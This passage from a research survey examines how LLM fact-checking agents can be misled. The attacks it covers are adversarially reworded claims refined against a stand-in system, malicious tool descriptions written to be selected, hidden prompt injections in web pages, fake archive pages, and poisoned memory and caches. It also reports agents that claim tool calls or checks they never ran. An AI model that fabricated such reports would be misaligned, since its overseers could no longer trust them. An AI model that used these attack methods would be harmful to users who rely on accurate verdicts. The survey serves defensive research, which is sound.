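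The families overlap. For example, replacing a name with a description weakens the search query and can also add a lookup. Ou and colleagues don't report results by family, so we can't tell from their results which kind of rewording does the most damage.

### Revising the claim against a stand-in

DECEIVE-AFC finds its rewrites by trial and error on a stand-in system, GPT-4o-search-preview, which is a version of GPT-4o with web search:

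1. GPT-4o rewrites the claim with one of the techniques.
2. The stand-in checks the rewritten claim and returns a verdict and a justification.
3. Another GPT-4o agent compares these with the results for the original claim and reports whether the verdict changed and how far the justification shifted.
4. A separate check tests whether the rewrite has kept the claim's meaning.
5. A planner stops the process, asks for another revision, or switches to a different technique or family.

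The loop runs for at most ten rounds. The rewriting model has access to its earlier attempts, but the stand-in checks each version without that history. More rounds raise the success rate, with diminishing returns. The attacker then submits the finished claim to the real target, whose operator never sees the failed attempts.

An attacker can also refine a claim by querying the target system. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) uses one language-model agent to rewrite the claim and another to improve the first one's instructions after each failure. The attack needs only the system's true-or-false verdicts and about ten queries, so a query limit wouldn't help much unless it was very strict. Across four systems, two of them real-world services, the attack succeeded on an average of 46.92% of claims, while older attacks reached at most 26.56%.

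### How far accuracy fell

Ou and colleagues used 1,642 claims from MOCHEG, split almost evenly between true and false, so guessing would score about 50%. They left out claims labelled "not enough information", which probably explains why DEFAME scores 78.7% on these claims but only 59.2% in its own paper.

They tested three systems. HiSS splits a claim into sub-claims and answers questions about each, LEMMA writes several search queries and gives the results to its base model, and DEFAME plans repeated searches. For comparison, they tried four character-level edits: replacing letters with numbers, using lookalike characters, swapping neighbouring letters and misspelling words phonetically. The table shows accuracy, and its third column gives the results for the most damaging of these edits.

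| System | Original claims | Worst character edit | DECEIVE-AFC | Attack success rate of DECEIVE-AFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 69.1% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 55.2% | 51.1% | 18.8% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 70.6% | 53.7% | 31.4% |
| Stand-in | 90.5% | not tested | 57.4% | 36.6% |

The rewrites lowered accuracy on all three targets, although the loop had used only the stand-in. The paper highlights DEFAME's drop from 78.7% to 53.7%, the largest of the three. HiSS and LEMMA each lost about 15 points. On LEMMA, the attack lowered accuracy only four points more than replacing letters with numbers did.

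Accuracy is a safer measure than attack success rate for comparing DECEIVE-AFC with the character edits. DECEIVE-AFC's success rate on each target is about a quarter larger than the fall in accuracy, while the two figures are nearly equal for most character edits. Ou and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The character edits are also a weak baseline, since language models handle typos well. The experiment doesn't include ordinary paraphrases for comparison, so the damage from the chosen techniques can't be separated from the damage any rewording would cause. It also doesn't include a second run on the original claims, although live search results can change between runs.

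The stand-in is highly accurate, and Ou and colleagues note that it can often find a published fact-check containing the original claim and its verdict. A rewrite could therefore succeed simply by making that article harder to find. They don't report whether the three targets could also find such articles. If the targets could, part of the fall in accuracy would come from losing this shortcut, which isn't available for a new rumour.

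Ou and colleagues also compared the system's justifications for the original and reworded claims. On a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, the justifications overlapped less when the attack succeeded (0.470) than when it failed (0.617). They conclude that the attack works by changing how the system uses and interprets evidence. That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because a justification for the opposite verdict has to differ from the original anyway.

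### Whether the reworded claim means the same thing

If rewording makes a false claim true, a system that supports the reworded claim is correct. DECEIVE-AFC's results therefore depend on whether its rewrites keep the original meaning.

During refinement, the original and reworded claims must have an embedding similarity of at least 0.85, and each must entail the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The final evaluation lowers the minimum similarity to 0.7 and requires only that the claims not contradict each other. If a rewrite passes only this looser test, people check that it keeps the original "factual intent".

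Relaxing the strict test is reasonable because several DECEIVE-AFC techniques add true background information, which the original claim doesn't entail. But "no contradiction" also allows much more serious changes, as these rewrites of "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" show.

| Rewrite | Each entails the other | Rewrite entails the original | No contradiction | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
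| The Eiffel Tower, which has three visitor levels, opened in 1899. | No | Yes | Yes | Refuted |
| The Eiffel Tower may have opened in 1899. | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| The Eiffel Tower opened in the late nineteenth century. | No | No | Yes | Supported |
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | No | No | No | Supported |

The vague version in the third row is true but doesn't contradict the false original. The hedged version in the second row uses speculative phrasing, which is one of DECEIVE-AFC's techniques. Requiring the rewrite to entail the original would solve both problems, because the rewrite could add to the original claim but not weaken it.

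The human checkers should have caught a rewrite like the one about the nineteenth century. But Ou and colleagues don't report how many rewrites needed a human check, how many people did the checking, how often the checkers disagreed or how many rewrites they rejected.

One experiment suggests that the validity tests filtered out some bad rewrites. With the meaning check in the loop, 42.1% of the stand-in's verdicts changed and 36.6% counted as valid successes, so the final evaluation rejected about one in eight changed verdicts. Without the check, 43.3% changed but only 23.1% counted, so the evaluation rejected nearly half. Changing a claim's meaning is evidently an easy way to change the verdict, so a loop that rewards changed verdicts will tend to change the meaning unless something prevents it.

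### Counting only valid rewrites: AtomEval

Researchers have long known that invalid claims can inflate an attack's score. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2019 contest in which teams wrote claims to mislead each other's fact-checkers. The organisers reduced each team's score according to how many of its claims human annotators found incorrect.

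Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, automate this check for reworded false claims. Their method breaks the original claim into small statements, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect its truth, such as dates or negations. A rewrite is valid only if it entails every one of these statements. It may add other facts. They then calculate

valid success rate = rewrites that change the verdict and are valid / false claims the verifier first got right

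One example in DECEIVE-AFC is the claim "Danger UXB is a desk", which is false because *Danger UXB* is a British television series. In one rewrite, GPT-4.1 changed the claim to say that *Danger UXB* is a television series. The verifier correctly stopped refuting it, but this still counts as a success under the ordinary attack success rate. Another GPT-4.1 rewrite kept the falsehood but mentioned that the desk shares its name with a television series, and this misled the verifier.

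Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Mistral-7B rewrite 400 false FEVER claims in five styles. They tested the rewrites on two verifiers trained for the task, one built on Gemma-7B and the other on the older, smaller BERT. The table shows some of the results. "Similar" counts only successes with a similarity score of at least 0.65.

| Rewriting style and model | Verifier | All successes | Similar | Valid |
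|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out details, Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | 78.4% | 32.0% | 0.3% |
| Leaving out details, GPT-4.1 | Gemma-7B | 41.1% | 40.3% | 2.1% |
| More complex wording, Mistral-7B | BERT | 90.0% | 60.7% | 15.1% |
| More complex wording, GPT-4.1 | BERT | 57.1% | 55.3% | 51.7% |
| More complex wording, GPT-4.1 | Gemma-7B | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% |

Nearly all the successes from leaving out details were invalid. Removing invalid rewrites also changes the ranking of the attackers. On BERT, Mistral's complex rewrites appear far more successful than GPT-4.1's when invalid ones are counted, but GPT-4.1 is well ahead once they are removed.

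To see how many attacks depended on the change in meaning, Cen and colleagues took 40 that had misled the verifier but failed the validity test, and had GPT-4.1 restore the original falsehood with as few edits as possible. All 40 then passed the test, but only nine still misled the verifier.

The validity test is also sometimes wrong. Its results matched two experts' labels on 87.5% of 400 rewrites, and about a fifth of the rewrites it accepted were invalid according to the experts. The valid success rates may therefore still be somewhat too high.

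AtomEval gives reason to doubt DECEIVE-AFC's similarity threshold in particular, because both studies calculate similarity with the same embedding model. With BERT as the verifier, GPT-4.1's successful rewrites that left out details had an average similarity of 0.84. Most such rewrites would pass DECEIVE-AFC's final threshold of 0.7, so the contradiction test and the human checkers would have to catch them.

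However, reducing DECEIVE-AFC's results by the same proportion would be wrong. AtomEval's rewriting models made a single attempt with no meaning check, whereas DECEIVE-AFC checks the meaning in every round. AtomEval's models also saw the correct evidence, which may have led them to correct the claim. GPT-4.1's complex rewrites, which are closer to what DECEIVE-AFC does, were mostly valid. Cen and colleagues didn't re-score DECEIVE-AFC's claims, so the valid share of its successes is unknown.

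The valid complex rewrites misled BERT about seven times as often as Gemma-7B. All of these tests supplied the correct evidence, so a stronger model may usually judge a complicated claim correctly once it has the right documents. If so, failed searches would harm current systems more than confused reasoning would. AtomEval can't test this because it has no search step.

### Persuasive wording

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, measured search and verification separately. They reworded claims with techniques common in propaganda, such as slogans, appeals to patriotism or popularity, repetition and deliberate vagueness. They kept the 15 of 23 techniques that preserved the claim's label in more than 80% of the examples they checked.

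One simulated attacker picks a technique at random. The other tries all 15 on each claim and keeps the version that most favours the wrong verdict. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa, an older language model trained to verify claims, when it had the correct evidence.

| Wording | FEVER | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 91.2% | 88.2% |
| Random technique | 76.4% | 72.6% |
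| Worst of 15 techniques | 16.4% | 25.0% |

FEVEROUS has longer claims than FEVER and more evidence per claim. The neutral paraphrase, which the DECEIVE-AFC experiments did not include, did little damage, so these models don't fail at every change of wording. Llama-3-8B gave similar results even without training on either dataset.

When the verifier had the correct evidence, a randomly chosen technique rarely got a false claim accepted. It changed 7.0% of "false" verdicts to "true" on FEVER and 3.9% on FEVEROUS. It did far more harm to true claims. RoBERTa then rejected 39.2% of them on FEVER and 44.9% on FEVEROUS, probably because the persuasive additions aren't in the evidence and a model that can answer only "true" or "false" then chooses "false". A system that can also answer "not enough evidence" might make fewer such errors.

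The worst-case results are harder to interpret. Annotators found that 90.22% of the rewrites in a sample kept their label, and most of the others had become impossible to verify. If each version had an independent 9.78% chance of being invalid, the chance of at least one invalid version among 15 would be 1 − 0.9022¹⁵, or about 79%. The worst-case attacker would tend to pick an invalid version when there was one, since it is more likely to change the verdict, so the sample doesn't show how many of the chosen rewrites were valid.

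Vague wording did the most damage overall. Leite and colleagues measured the share of relevant evidence that appeared in the top five search results. On FEVER, a randomly chosen technique lowered this share by 17.4 points for keyword search and 8.0 points for semantic search, while vague wording lowered it by 52.8 and 42.0 points.

In one example, the original claim is that the Malaysian plover's eggs take 50 days to incubate. The vague version changes this to about a month and a half, which is still wrong, since the evidence gives about 30 days. But it also replaces the bird's name with "the species". Without the name, no search could find the right page, and no reader could tell which bird the claim was about. The annotators saw the correct evidence with each rewrite, so they could fill in a missing name, but the search system couldn't. Some of the loss in search quality therefore comes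 from claims that nobody could check without more context.

Another example seems to be mislabelled. The claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record is labelled false, but the evidence printed beside it also describes the album that way. The rewrite adds that true fans of American music must recognise this. RoBERTa then classified the rewritten claim as true, which counts as a successful attack.

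### Restating the claim and other defences

The most direct defence is to restate the claim in plain language before searching. Bethany and colleagues tested a version of this after noticing that their attack made claims harder to read. Simplifying the text first reduced the attack's effectiveness by up to 65.18%, though the usual benefit is probably smaller. Paraphrasing did little against Fact2Fiction because the false documents still matched the claim's meaning, but it may help more against DECEIVE-AFC, which relies on the claim's wording.

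Simplification should work well on double negatives and nested clauses, but it can't restore information that the claim no longer contains. If a post mentions only "the species", the system has to find the name in the surrounding text or a picture, ask the user, or answer "not enough evidence". Simplifying a claim can also remove an important qualifier, just as splitting it can. To prevent this, the system could accept a simplified claim only if it still entails the original, though none of these studies tested such a check.

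Ou and colleagues propose two other defences but did not test them. One is to train the base model on pairs of original and reworded claims, so that it learns to recognise when both make the same statement. This might work against familiar techniques, but an attacker can look for new ones. Leite and colleagues also warn that such training may not restore accuracy, and they leave defences to future work. The other proposal is to check the intermediate steps: whether the system has interpreted the claim correctly, whether its search queries are relevant, and whether its evidence is reliable.

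In comparisons by Leite and colleagues, better evidence and better search both helped. Without evidence, vague wording got 73% of false FEVER claims and 65% of false FEVEROUS claims accepted. The correct evidence reduced this to 38% and 15%. Searching by meaning lost less relevant material than matching words did. But when the attacker could choose the most damaging of the 15 rewrites for each claim, neither kind of search found more than 9% of the relevant material.

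A system could also check both the original wording and a plain restatement, and send the claim to a human if the verdicts differ. This would roughly double the processing, and it would miss an attack that misled the system under both wordings. None of these studies tested this approach.

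## Choosing the wrong tool or trusting what a tool returns

A fact-checking system can split a claim sensibly and still choose a tool that can't settle it. This can happen with miscaptioned photographs, because the picture is real and often only the date or place in the caption is wrong.

Take an invented case. A photograph shows people wading past the railway station in Lyon, and the caption says it was taken this week. It has rained heavily in Lyon this week, but the photograph is from a flood in 2018. A fact-checker might have these tools:

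| Tool | Likely result | What the result tells the system |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | News of heavy rain in Lyon | The caption is plausible |
| Image search by keywords | Other pictures of the station | The place is probably right |
| Geolocation | France | The country is right |
| Detector of AI-generated images | A real photograph | Nothing about the date |
| Reverse image search | The same picture on a news page from 2018 | The date is wrong |
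| Database of earlier fact-checks | An article about this picture, if anyone has checked it before | Possibly the whole answer |

The first four results are correct and fit the caption, so a system that stopped there would probably support a false claim.

### How a model picks a tool

The base model picks the tool that seems to suit the question from its name and a short description, without seeing the program behind it. When an agent has a large library of tools, as in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a search component first returns the few descriptions closest in meaning to the task, and the language model picks one of them. DEFAME has only four tools, so all the descriptions can fit in the prompt.

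A tool's description explains what the tool is for, but not how well it works. In *MM-VeriAgent*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested possible tools for checking posts that combine text and an image. Two were detectors of AI-generated images. On a test set in which half the images were genuine, one was right 94% of the time and the other 31%, which is worse than guessing. A model given only each detector's purpose has no basis for choosing between them. Li and colleagues dropped the less accurate detector, along with every other tool that did no better than GPT-5-mini without tools.

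### The wrong tool

Because the caption names a place, the model may well start with geolocation, which returns France. A web search then confirms the rain, and an image search finds the same station. The record now contains three findings that agree with the caption. This is unsafe planning because each step looks reasonable but none could have revealed the wrong date.

Giving a model more tools doesn't always help. Li and colleagues used posts from MMFakeBench, a benchmark with four types of post: genuine posts, posts with false text, posts with a manipulated or AI-generated image, and posts whose image doesn't match the text. They tested each of two models without tools, with the smaller toolset of an earlier system called MMD-Agent, and with their own nine tools.

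| Model | Tools | Accuracy, real or fake | Accuracy, four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 72.8% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMD-Agent | 72.5% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Nine tools | 70.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 78.6% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | MMD-Agent | 82.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Nine tools | 85.7% | 57.1% |

The small model did worse with nine tools than with none. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising fakes with nine tools than with MMD-Agent's set, but worse at identifying what was wrong with them. Li and colleagues attribute the worse results to the larger number of choices. But MMD-Agent also runs its tools in much the same order every time, which could explain the difference instead.

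A fixed order may be safer for photographs, because the system would then run a reverse image search on every one. In DEFAME, a fixed order lowered accuracy only slightly but required much more computation.

Training can also improve tool use. The small model's accuracy on the four types rose from 26.0% to 70.4% after it was trained on 10,000 posts, partly by trial and error with rewards for correct labels and relevant evidence. Li and colleagues don't compare it with the same model trained on those posts without tools, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the benchmark. Even choosing the best tool every time might not expose the Lyon photograph, because none of the nine tools is a reverse image search. The tool for mismatched images only describes the picture, and a description such as "people wading past a station" would fit the caption.

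Another system, AgentFact, has a separate planner. According to *RW-Post* (2025), its instructions suggest techniques such as tracing an item's origin and checking whether dates agree, either of which should lead to the 2018 page. Planning helped, but access to the right kind of evidence mattered more in tests reported in *RW-Post* (2026), a later paper with the same title. Removing the planner lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 52.7%, while removing text search lowered it to 37.3%.

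### A badly formed query

A reverse image search uses the picture itself as the query, but a text search requires the model to describe the picture in words, and "flooded station France" could match dozens of floods.

*LocationAgent* (2026) describes a system that works out where a photograph was taken. With only text search, the system identified the city less often than its base model did without tools. It tended to write vague queries, such as "cities with supertall skyscrapers", and the results sometimes misled it. Its instructions also required evidence for every answer, so it couldn't fall back on what the model recognised in the picture. Fact-checkers often have the same rule, for good reasons, but it makes a bad query more harmful.

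A good query can also return a page about the right place but the wrong event, such as one from another year. In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks images without captions. To catch such mismatches, it opens source pages and compares their pictures with the original. On 1,527 test images, these tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy only from 75.9% to 78.1%, but the share of its answers that passed a strict test for sufficient evidence rose from 3.7% to 50.5%. The tools mostly gave the model better evidence for verdicts it could often guess from the picture.

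### Stopping too early

The system might read about the rain in Lyon, decide that this is enough and never look for an older copy of the photograph. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which classifies the planning errors of general AI agents, calls this a "premature conclusion", meaning that the agent gives a result before completing the necessary steps.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) studied why a fact-checking agent stops when nobody is attacking it. The agent, built on a small Qwen 3.5 model, checked 293 text claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 (a set of deliberately difficult claims) and AVeriTeC, with up to 12 decisions and six searches per claim. In one test, each AVeriTeC claim came with a tiny evidence store containing only the annotators' questions and answers. The agent declared itself done on all 100 claims, although its notes still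 listed an open question for 31 of them.

With the full evidence stores, the agent declared itself finished on 119 of the 293 claims. It reached the step limit on 103 and stopped on the other 71 because it had repeated an earlier action. So more than half of the searches ended for reasons unrelated to whether the evidence was sufficient.

Longer searches didn't clearly improve the verdicts. The agent needed about eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one for a system that searched once, using the claim as its query. The agent was four points more accurate on FEVER and six on AVeriTeC, but five points less accurate on FEVER 2.0, all within the margin of error. On 714 further claims based on Wikipedia, the single search was 1.5 points ahead, also within the margin of error. On FEVER, the agent found the complete evidence for 48 claims but passed all of it to the final judgement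 for only 43.

This seems to conflict with the results for DEFAME, which did much worse when it could search only once. The difference may come from the base model, since DEFAME used the much larger GPT-4o. It may also matter that DEFAME can switch to a different kind of tool in its second round, while the agent of Pavlíček and colleagues could only search the same text collection in another way. For example, after three searches for news about rain, a fourth would add nothing about the Lyon photograph, but a reverse image search would settle the matter.

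### Reporting a check that never ran

Suppose the system's justification states that a reverse image search found no earlier copies of the photograph. Readers can't tell whether the search ran and found nothing, whether it failed and returned an empty result, or whether the model made up the claim. Even a real search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the photograph is new, because the search engine may not have indexed an earlier copy.

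In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) found this kind of false report in agents for finance, healthcare and code generation. Some agents claimed to have logged or updated something without calling the tool, and some skipped mandatory checks. Their answers looked fine, so the problem showed only in the log of tool calls. These agents weren't fact-checkers, and Bousetouane works for the company behind the testing software. Still, this type of error is easy to verify by checking whether the call appears in the log.

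*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) sets out an audit for such claims. The auditor finds the tool call behind each reported check, confirms that it returned relevant data, tests whether the data support the statement, and counts the sources the agent opened, since an agent that opened only one hasn't cross-checked anything. A fact-checker could apply this automatically by refusing to publish a sentence about a reverse image search unless the log contains a successful one. Pavlíček and colleagues similarly required their agent to open a passage before using it as evidence. Such rules catch invented checks, but they don't help if the agent opened a page that was false.

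### Tool descriptions written to be chosen

An attacker can exploit the way models choose tools by publishing a tool with a carefully written description. In ToolHijacker, Shi and colleagues' version of this attack, the attacker can't see the agent's model, search component or other tools, and practises on a stand-in system.

The malicious description has two parts, much like a document planted in a PoisonedRAG attack. The first part resembles likely user requests, so that the search returns the tool. The second gets the language model to choose it. In one test with GPT-4o, the agent chose the malicious tool 5% of the time with only the first part, 63% with only the second, and 99% with both.

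Shi and colleagues tested the attack on eight models from 2023 and 2024 and two tool libraries, one with 199 honest tools and the other with 9,650. They picked seven tasks for each library and worded each task in 100 ways. Without an attack, GPT-4o chose a suitable tool at least 98% of the time. After they added one malicious tool, GPT-4o chose it for 96% of requests with the smaller library and 85% with the larger one. The lowest rate for any model was 70%. Merely telling GPT-4o to choose the tool worked only 4% and 27% of the time.

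The tested defences did little to stop the attack. Two methods that train a model to ignore planted instructions failed, and the attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time against one of them. A filter for improbable text missed 86% of the malicious tool descriptions that a language model had written, at a setting that flagged fewer than 1% of legitimate ones. Filtering is hard because every legitimate description also explains why the tool suits certain tasks.

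In the Lyon case, a malicious tool could pose as a reverse image search and always report that no earlier copies exist. But Shi and colleagues measured only which tool the agent chose, and their agents weren't fact-checkers. DEFAME's developers chose its four tools themselves, so outsiders have no tool library to publish to. The danger is greater for a system that picks tools from an open marketplace, particularly because some tools can change their descriptions after a user has approved them. An operator could limit the risk by approving a short list of tools and blocking any whose description changes.

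Nobody seems to have published an experiment that manipulates a fact-checker's choice of tools or its planning. Li and colleagues, Pavlíček and colleagues and the two *RW-Post* papers studied tool use or planning in fact-checkers, but without an attacker. The risk of deliberate manipulation is therefore inferred from other agents, as in the survey by Wei and colleagues. The same is true of the risk from attacks that alter a stored plan, which depend on what the system keeps in memory.

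### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

A tool can also work correctly and still return a deceptive page. Suppose the reverse image search finds two pages with the Lyon photograph, both published by the attacker. One contains hidden text instructing any AI system that reads it to label the picture authentic. The other looks like a photo archive and gives this week's date, a photographer's name and a short account of the flood.

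The page with the hidden order is a prompt injection. A model can safely ignore all such orders because a web page has no authority over a fact-checker. A filter can also look for them, since a command usually differs from ordinary text. He and colleagues planted plain orders of this kind against DEFAME and InFact and found them little more effective than repeating the claim.

The fake archive page is an attack by content. It contains no instructions for a filter to detect, and a genuine archive page would look the same. The system cannot ignore such information in general, because the purpose of the search is to find and use it. Schlichtkrull therefore argues that an agent's openness to persuasion is useful in itself, and that the difficulty is knowing when not to be persuaded.

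Injected instructions and deceptive claims can look very similar. In one of Schlichtkrull's examples, a website sells airline tickets for £100 and tells the agent to ignore cheaper competitors. In the other, the site charges the same price but promises to refund 90% after three days. A filter for instructions might catch the first offer, but whether the second is an excellent deal or a scam depends on whether the promise is true.

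### Sixty attacks on nineteen models

Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4 to test how often this misleads models. There were ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each scenario, a model received a user's task and a misleading text it had supposedly found online, such as an advertisement for an investment scheme with monthly returns of 8% to 12%. The model then had to decide whether to pass the text on to the user. The misled rate is the share of scenarios in which it decided to do so.

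Schlichtkrull repeated the test with a sentence refuting the text, with a warning about the text's source, and with both. The table shows five of the 19 models and the average across all 19, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
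| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of 19 models | 88% | 39% | 15% | 5% |

Without help, Claude Sonnet 4 was misled least often, but it still passed along more than half the texts. Fake charities fooled almost every model every time, while financial claims fooled models about 70% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably better. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was misled in 95.0% of scenarios, compared with 78.3% for the 8B version.

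Grok 3's misled rate also depended on its instructions. It fell from 91.7% to 65.0% with the official prompt used on the social network X, which includes warnings against trusting sources blindly. The same prompt without those warnings still lowered the rate to 70.0%, so most of the improvement came from something else in the prompt.

The source warnings worked better than the fact-checks for every model, which suggests that information about who published a page is especially useful. However, every text in the experiment was misleading and every warning was correct. A model that rejected everything would have scored a perfect 0%, and Schlichtkrull doesn't report how often the models would reject honest information. The low rates for Llama 3.1 8B may partly reflect a tendency to reject any text that comes with a warning. The models also had only one text and couldn't search for more information.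 They all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

### Fact-checking as a defence, and its limits

Schlichtkrull's proposed defence has five steps. For the fake archive page about Lyon, they would work like this:

1. **Choose what to check.** Checking everything would be slow and expensive, so the agent picks claims that are doubtful or could do harm. The date of the photograph decides the verdict, so it qualifies.
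2. **Look for other evidence.** The agent searches for independent sources, including databases of earlier fact-checks such as Google's FactCheck Explorer. Researchers often exclude these databases from benchmarks because they give away the answer, but a live system has no reason to avoid them.
3. **Examine the source.** The agent finds out who runs the archive and whether it has published false information before.
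4. **Decide what to believe.** It weighs the archive's date against the other evidence. It also needs a rule for cases in which there is no other evidence or the evidence conflicts.
5. **Explain the decision.** The agent tells the user which sources it rejected and why.

Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and source warnings for each scenario instead of running these steps. The results therefore show that models can use a correct warning, but not that a fact-checking system would have produced one.

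Schlichtkrull concedes that the fact-checker might be wrong, and puts the accuracy of the best systems on real-world claims at 60% to 65%. To illustrate the effect roughly, suppose a fact-checker produces a correct refutation and source warning for 65% of misleading texts and nothing for the rest. With the average misled rates from the table, the agent would pass on 0.65 × 5% + 0.35 × 88%, or about 34%, of the texts, compared with 88% without the fact-checker. The result would be worse if the fact-checker sometimes confirmed a false text, because the agent would have an extra reason to trust the text.

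Schlichtkrull acknowledges that attackers could also target the fact-checker, by planting false evidence in its sources or wording their claims to mislead it, and advises caution before letting agents make payments or take other risky actions. In the Lyon photograph example, an attacker who can create one fake archive can create several, along with a fake photographer's profile that links to them. A second fact-checker that searched the same web would find the same pages. The original 2018 news page would still contradict them, but that helps only if the search returns it and the system gives it more weight than the newer pages.

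## False information that persists in notes and memory

Many fact-checking systems save information for later use, so a false finding can outlast the page it came from. If the attacker in the Lyon example deletes the fake photo archive the day after a system reads it, the damage may continue unless the system saved nothing.

### Three kinds of stored context

A fact-checker can keep a record of the current check, a store of earlier verdicts, and a memory of evidence or lessons that it carries from one task to the next.

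| Stored context | Who writes to it | When the system reads it | How long an error lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the current check | The base model, using pages it has retrieved | At later steps of the same check | Until the check ends, unless the system saves the finding elsewhere |
| Cached verdicts and matched fact-checks | The system after each check, or the journalists who published the fact-check | When a new claim resembles an old one | Until someone corrects or deletes the entry |
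| Memory kept across tasks | The base model, usually after a check | At the start of later checks on related subjects | Until someone removes it, along with any later findings based on it |

An attacker could break into the storage and edit any of these, or publish a page that the system reads and saves. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) considers publishing a page more realistic, because breaking into the storage would require the user's credentials.

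DEFAME's growing report is a record of the first kind. *EAVer* (2026) describes another, in a system that checks long answers. The system groups claims by the person or thing they concern, searches once for each group that contains a claim the model is unsure about, and writes a memo before judging the group's claims. Grouping saves searches, but one false memo about a politician could affect the verdict on every claim about that politician in the answer.

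Reusing verdicts is an older idea. The survey *Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) describes "claim matching", in which a system looks for an earlier fact-check of the same claim so that nobody has to check it again. The task in *That is a Known Lie* (2020) is to find earlier fact-checks that help verify a claim or one of its sub-claims. If the match covers only a sub-claim, applying the old verdict to the whole claim could be wrong. *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) adds that the two claims may differ in how specific they are, who made them and when. For example, a verdict on "Unemployment fell this year" may not hold for the same claim made a year later.

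*MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checker with the third kind of memory. It saves evidence, not verdicts, and files it under the people, places and things named in the claim. Before checking a new claim, it retrieves saved evidence about the same subjects and adds it to the base model's first prompt. With GPT-5-mini as the base model, memory cut tool calls across five datasets from 1,840 to 948 and raised the F1 score on each by 0.02 to 0.06. The saved evidence also helped Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model that had no tools of its own in that test.

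These tests involved no attacker. After checking a claim, MERMAID filters what it has collected and keeps items such as the evidence it used in its decision. That makes sense when the evidence is accurate, but a false document that decided the verdict would pass the same filter. The system also searches about half as often when it has memories, so it has fewer chances to find a page that contradicts them.

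Memory can also hold lessons about how to work. In *LifeMem* (2026), an agent checking FEVER claims receives "skills" extracted from past tasks and is told it must follow them closely. A bad lesson, such as to stop searching once any archive gives a date, could cause errors on unrelated claims.

Nobody seems to have published an attack on the memory of MERMAID or any other fact-checker. He et al. attacked fact-checkers by planting documents in the evidence store rather than in memory. The experiments in the rest of this section tested web agents, chat assistants, office agents and general caches, so their relevance to fact-checkers is an inference.

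### One false finding, two wrong verdicts

In an invented example, a system first checks the claim that a photograph shows the railway station in Lyon under water in the first week of March. It finds an attacker's fake archive page, rates the claim as supported and saves the note "The station was under water in early March" under "Lyon station". The attacker then deletes the page.

In April, somebody submits a different claim, that flooding closed the station for two days in March. The new search returns reports of heavy rain and some general pages about the station. All are accurate, but none mentions a closure. Nothing contradicts the claim either, because newspapers rarely report that a station stayed open. The right verdict is therefore "not enough evidence".

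But the system also retrieves its note. Given heavy rain, a station under water and a claim that flooding closed the station, it may well answer "supported". If it saves that verdict too, a third check could treat the closure as established. An investigator who looked only at the evidence retrieved in April would find nothing wrong with it, but rerunning the April check with an empty memory would reveal the problem.

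The note also left out information that might have led the model to treat the claim as doubtful. The original finding was that an unknown archive gave a date for a picture, but the note presents a flood as fact. *FACTWASH* (2026) proposes checks that compare a saved memory with its source to find missing hedges, conditions, dates and attributions, as well as statements that the source had denied. These checks don't test whether the source was right, but a note that still included "according to an unknown archive" would be easier to question in April.

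### Getting a false answer into a cache

A semantic cache saves a language model's answers and reuses them for similar questions. It converts each question into an embedding, and if a new question's embedding is close enough to a stored one, it returns the stored answer without calling the model.

An attacker who can only ask questions can still plant a false answer in a cache that matches queries by embedding similarity. In the threat model of *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), the attacker writes a query whose embedding is close to that of a question other people will ask, but which gets the model to answer falsely. The cache saves the answer and returns it to the next person who asks the ordinary question. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) points out that agents also cache intermediate results, so one false answer can misdirect later planning and tool calls.

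A cache of verdicts might be vulnerable to a slower version of this attack. The attacker would publish false pages, submit the claim, wait for the system to save its verdict and then remove the pages. The wrong verdict would remain in the cache after the pages were gone.

*LaCache* (2026) tested a defence for general caches that has the model begin a fresh answer, then compares its first few words with the cache before reusing anything. This reduced the attack's hits to almost zero and kept over 90% of the cache's usefulness. It would probably work less well for verdicts on recent news because, without a new search, the model's opening words could reflect only what it learned in training.

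### Corrupted plans

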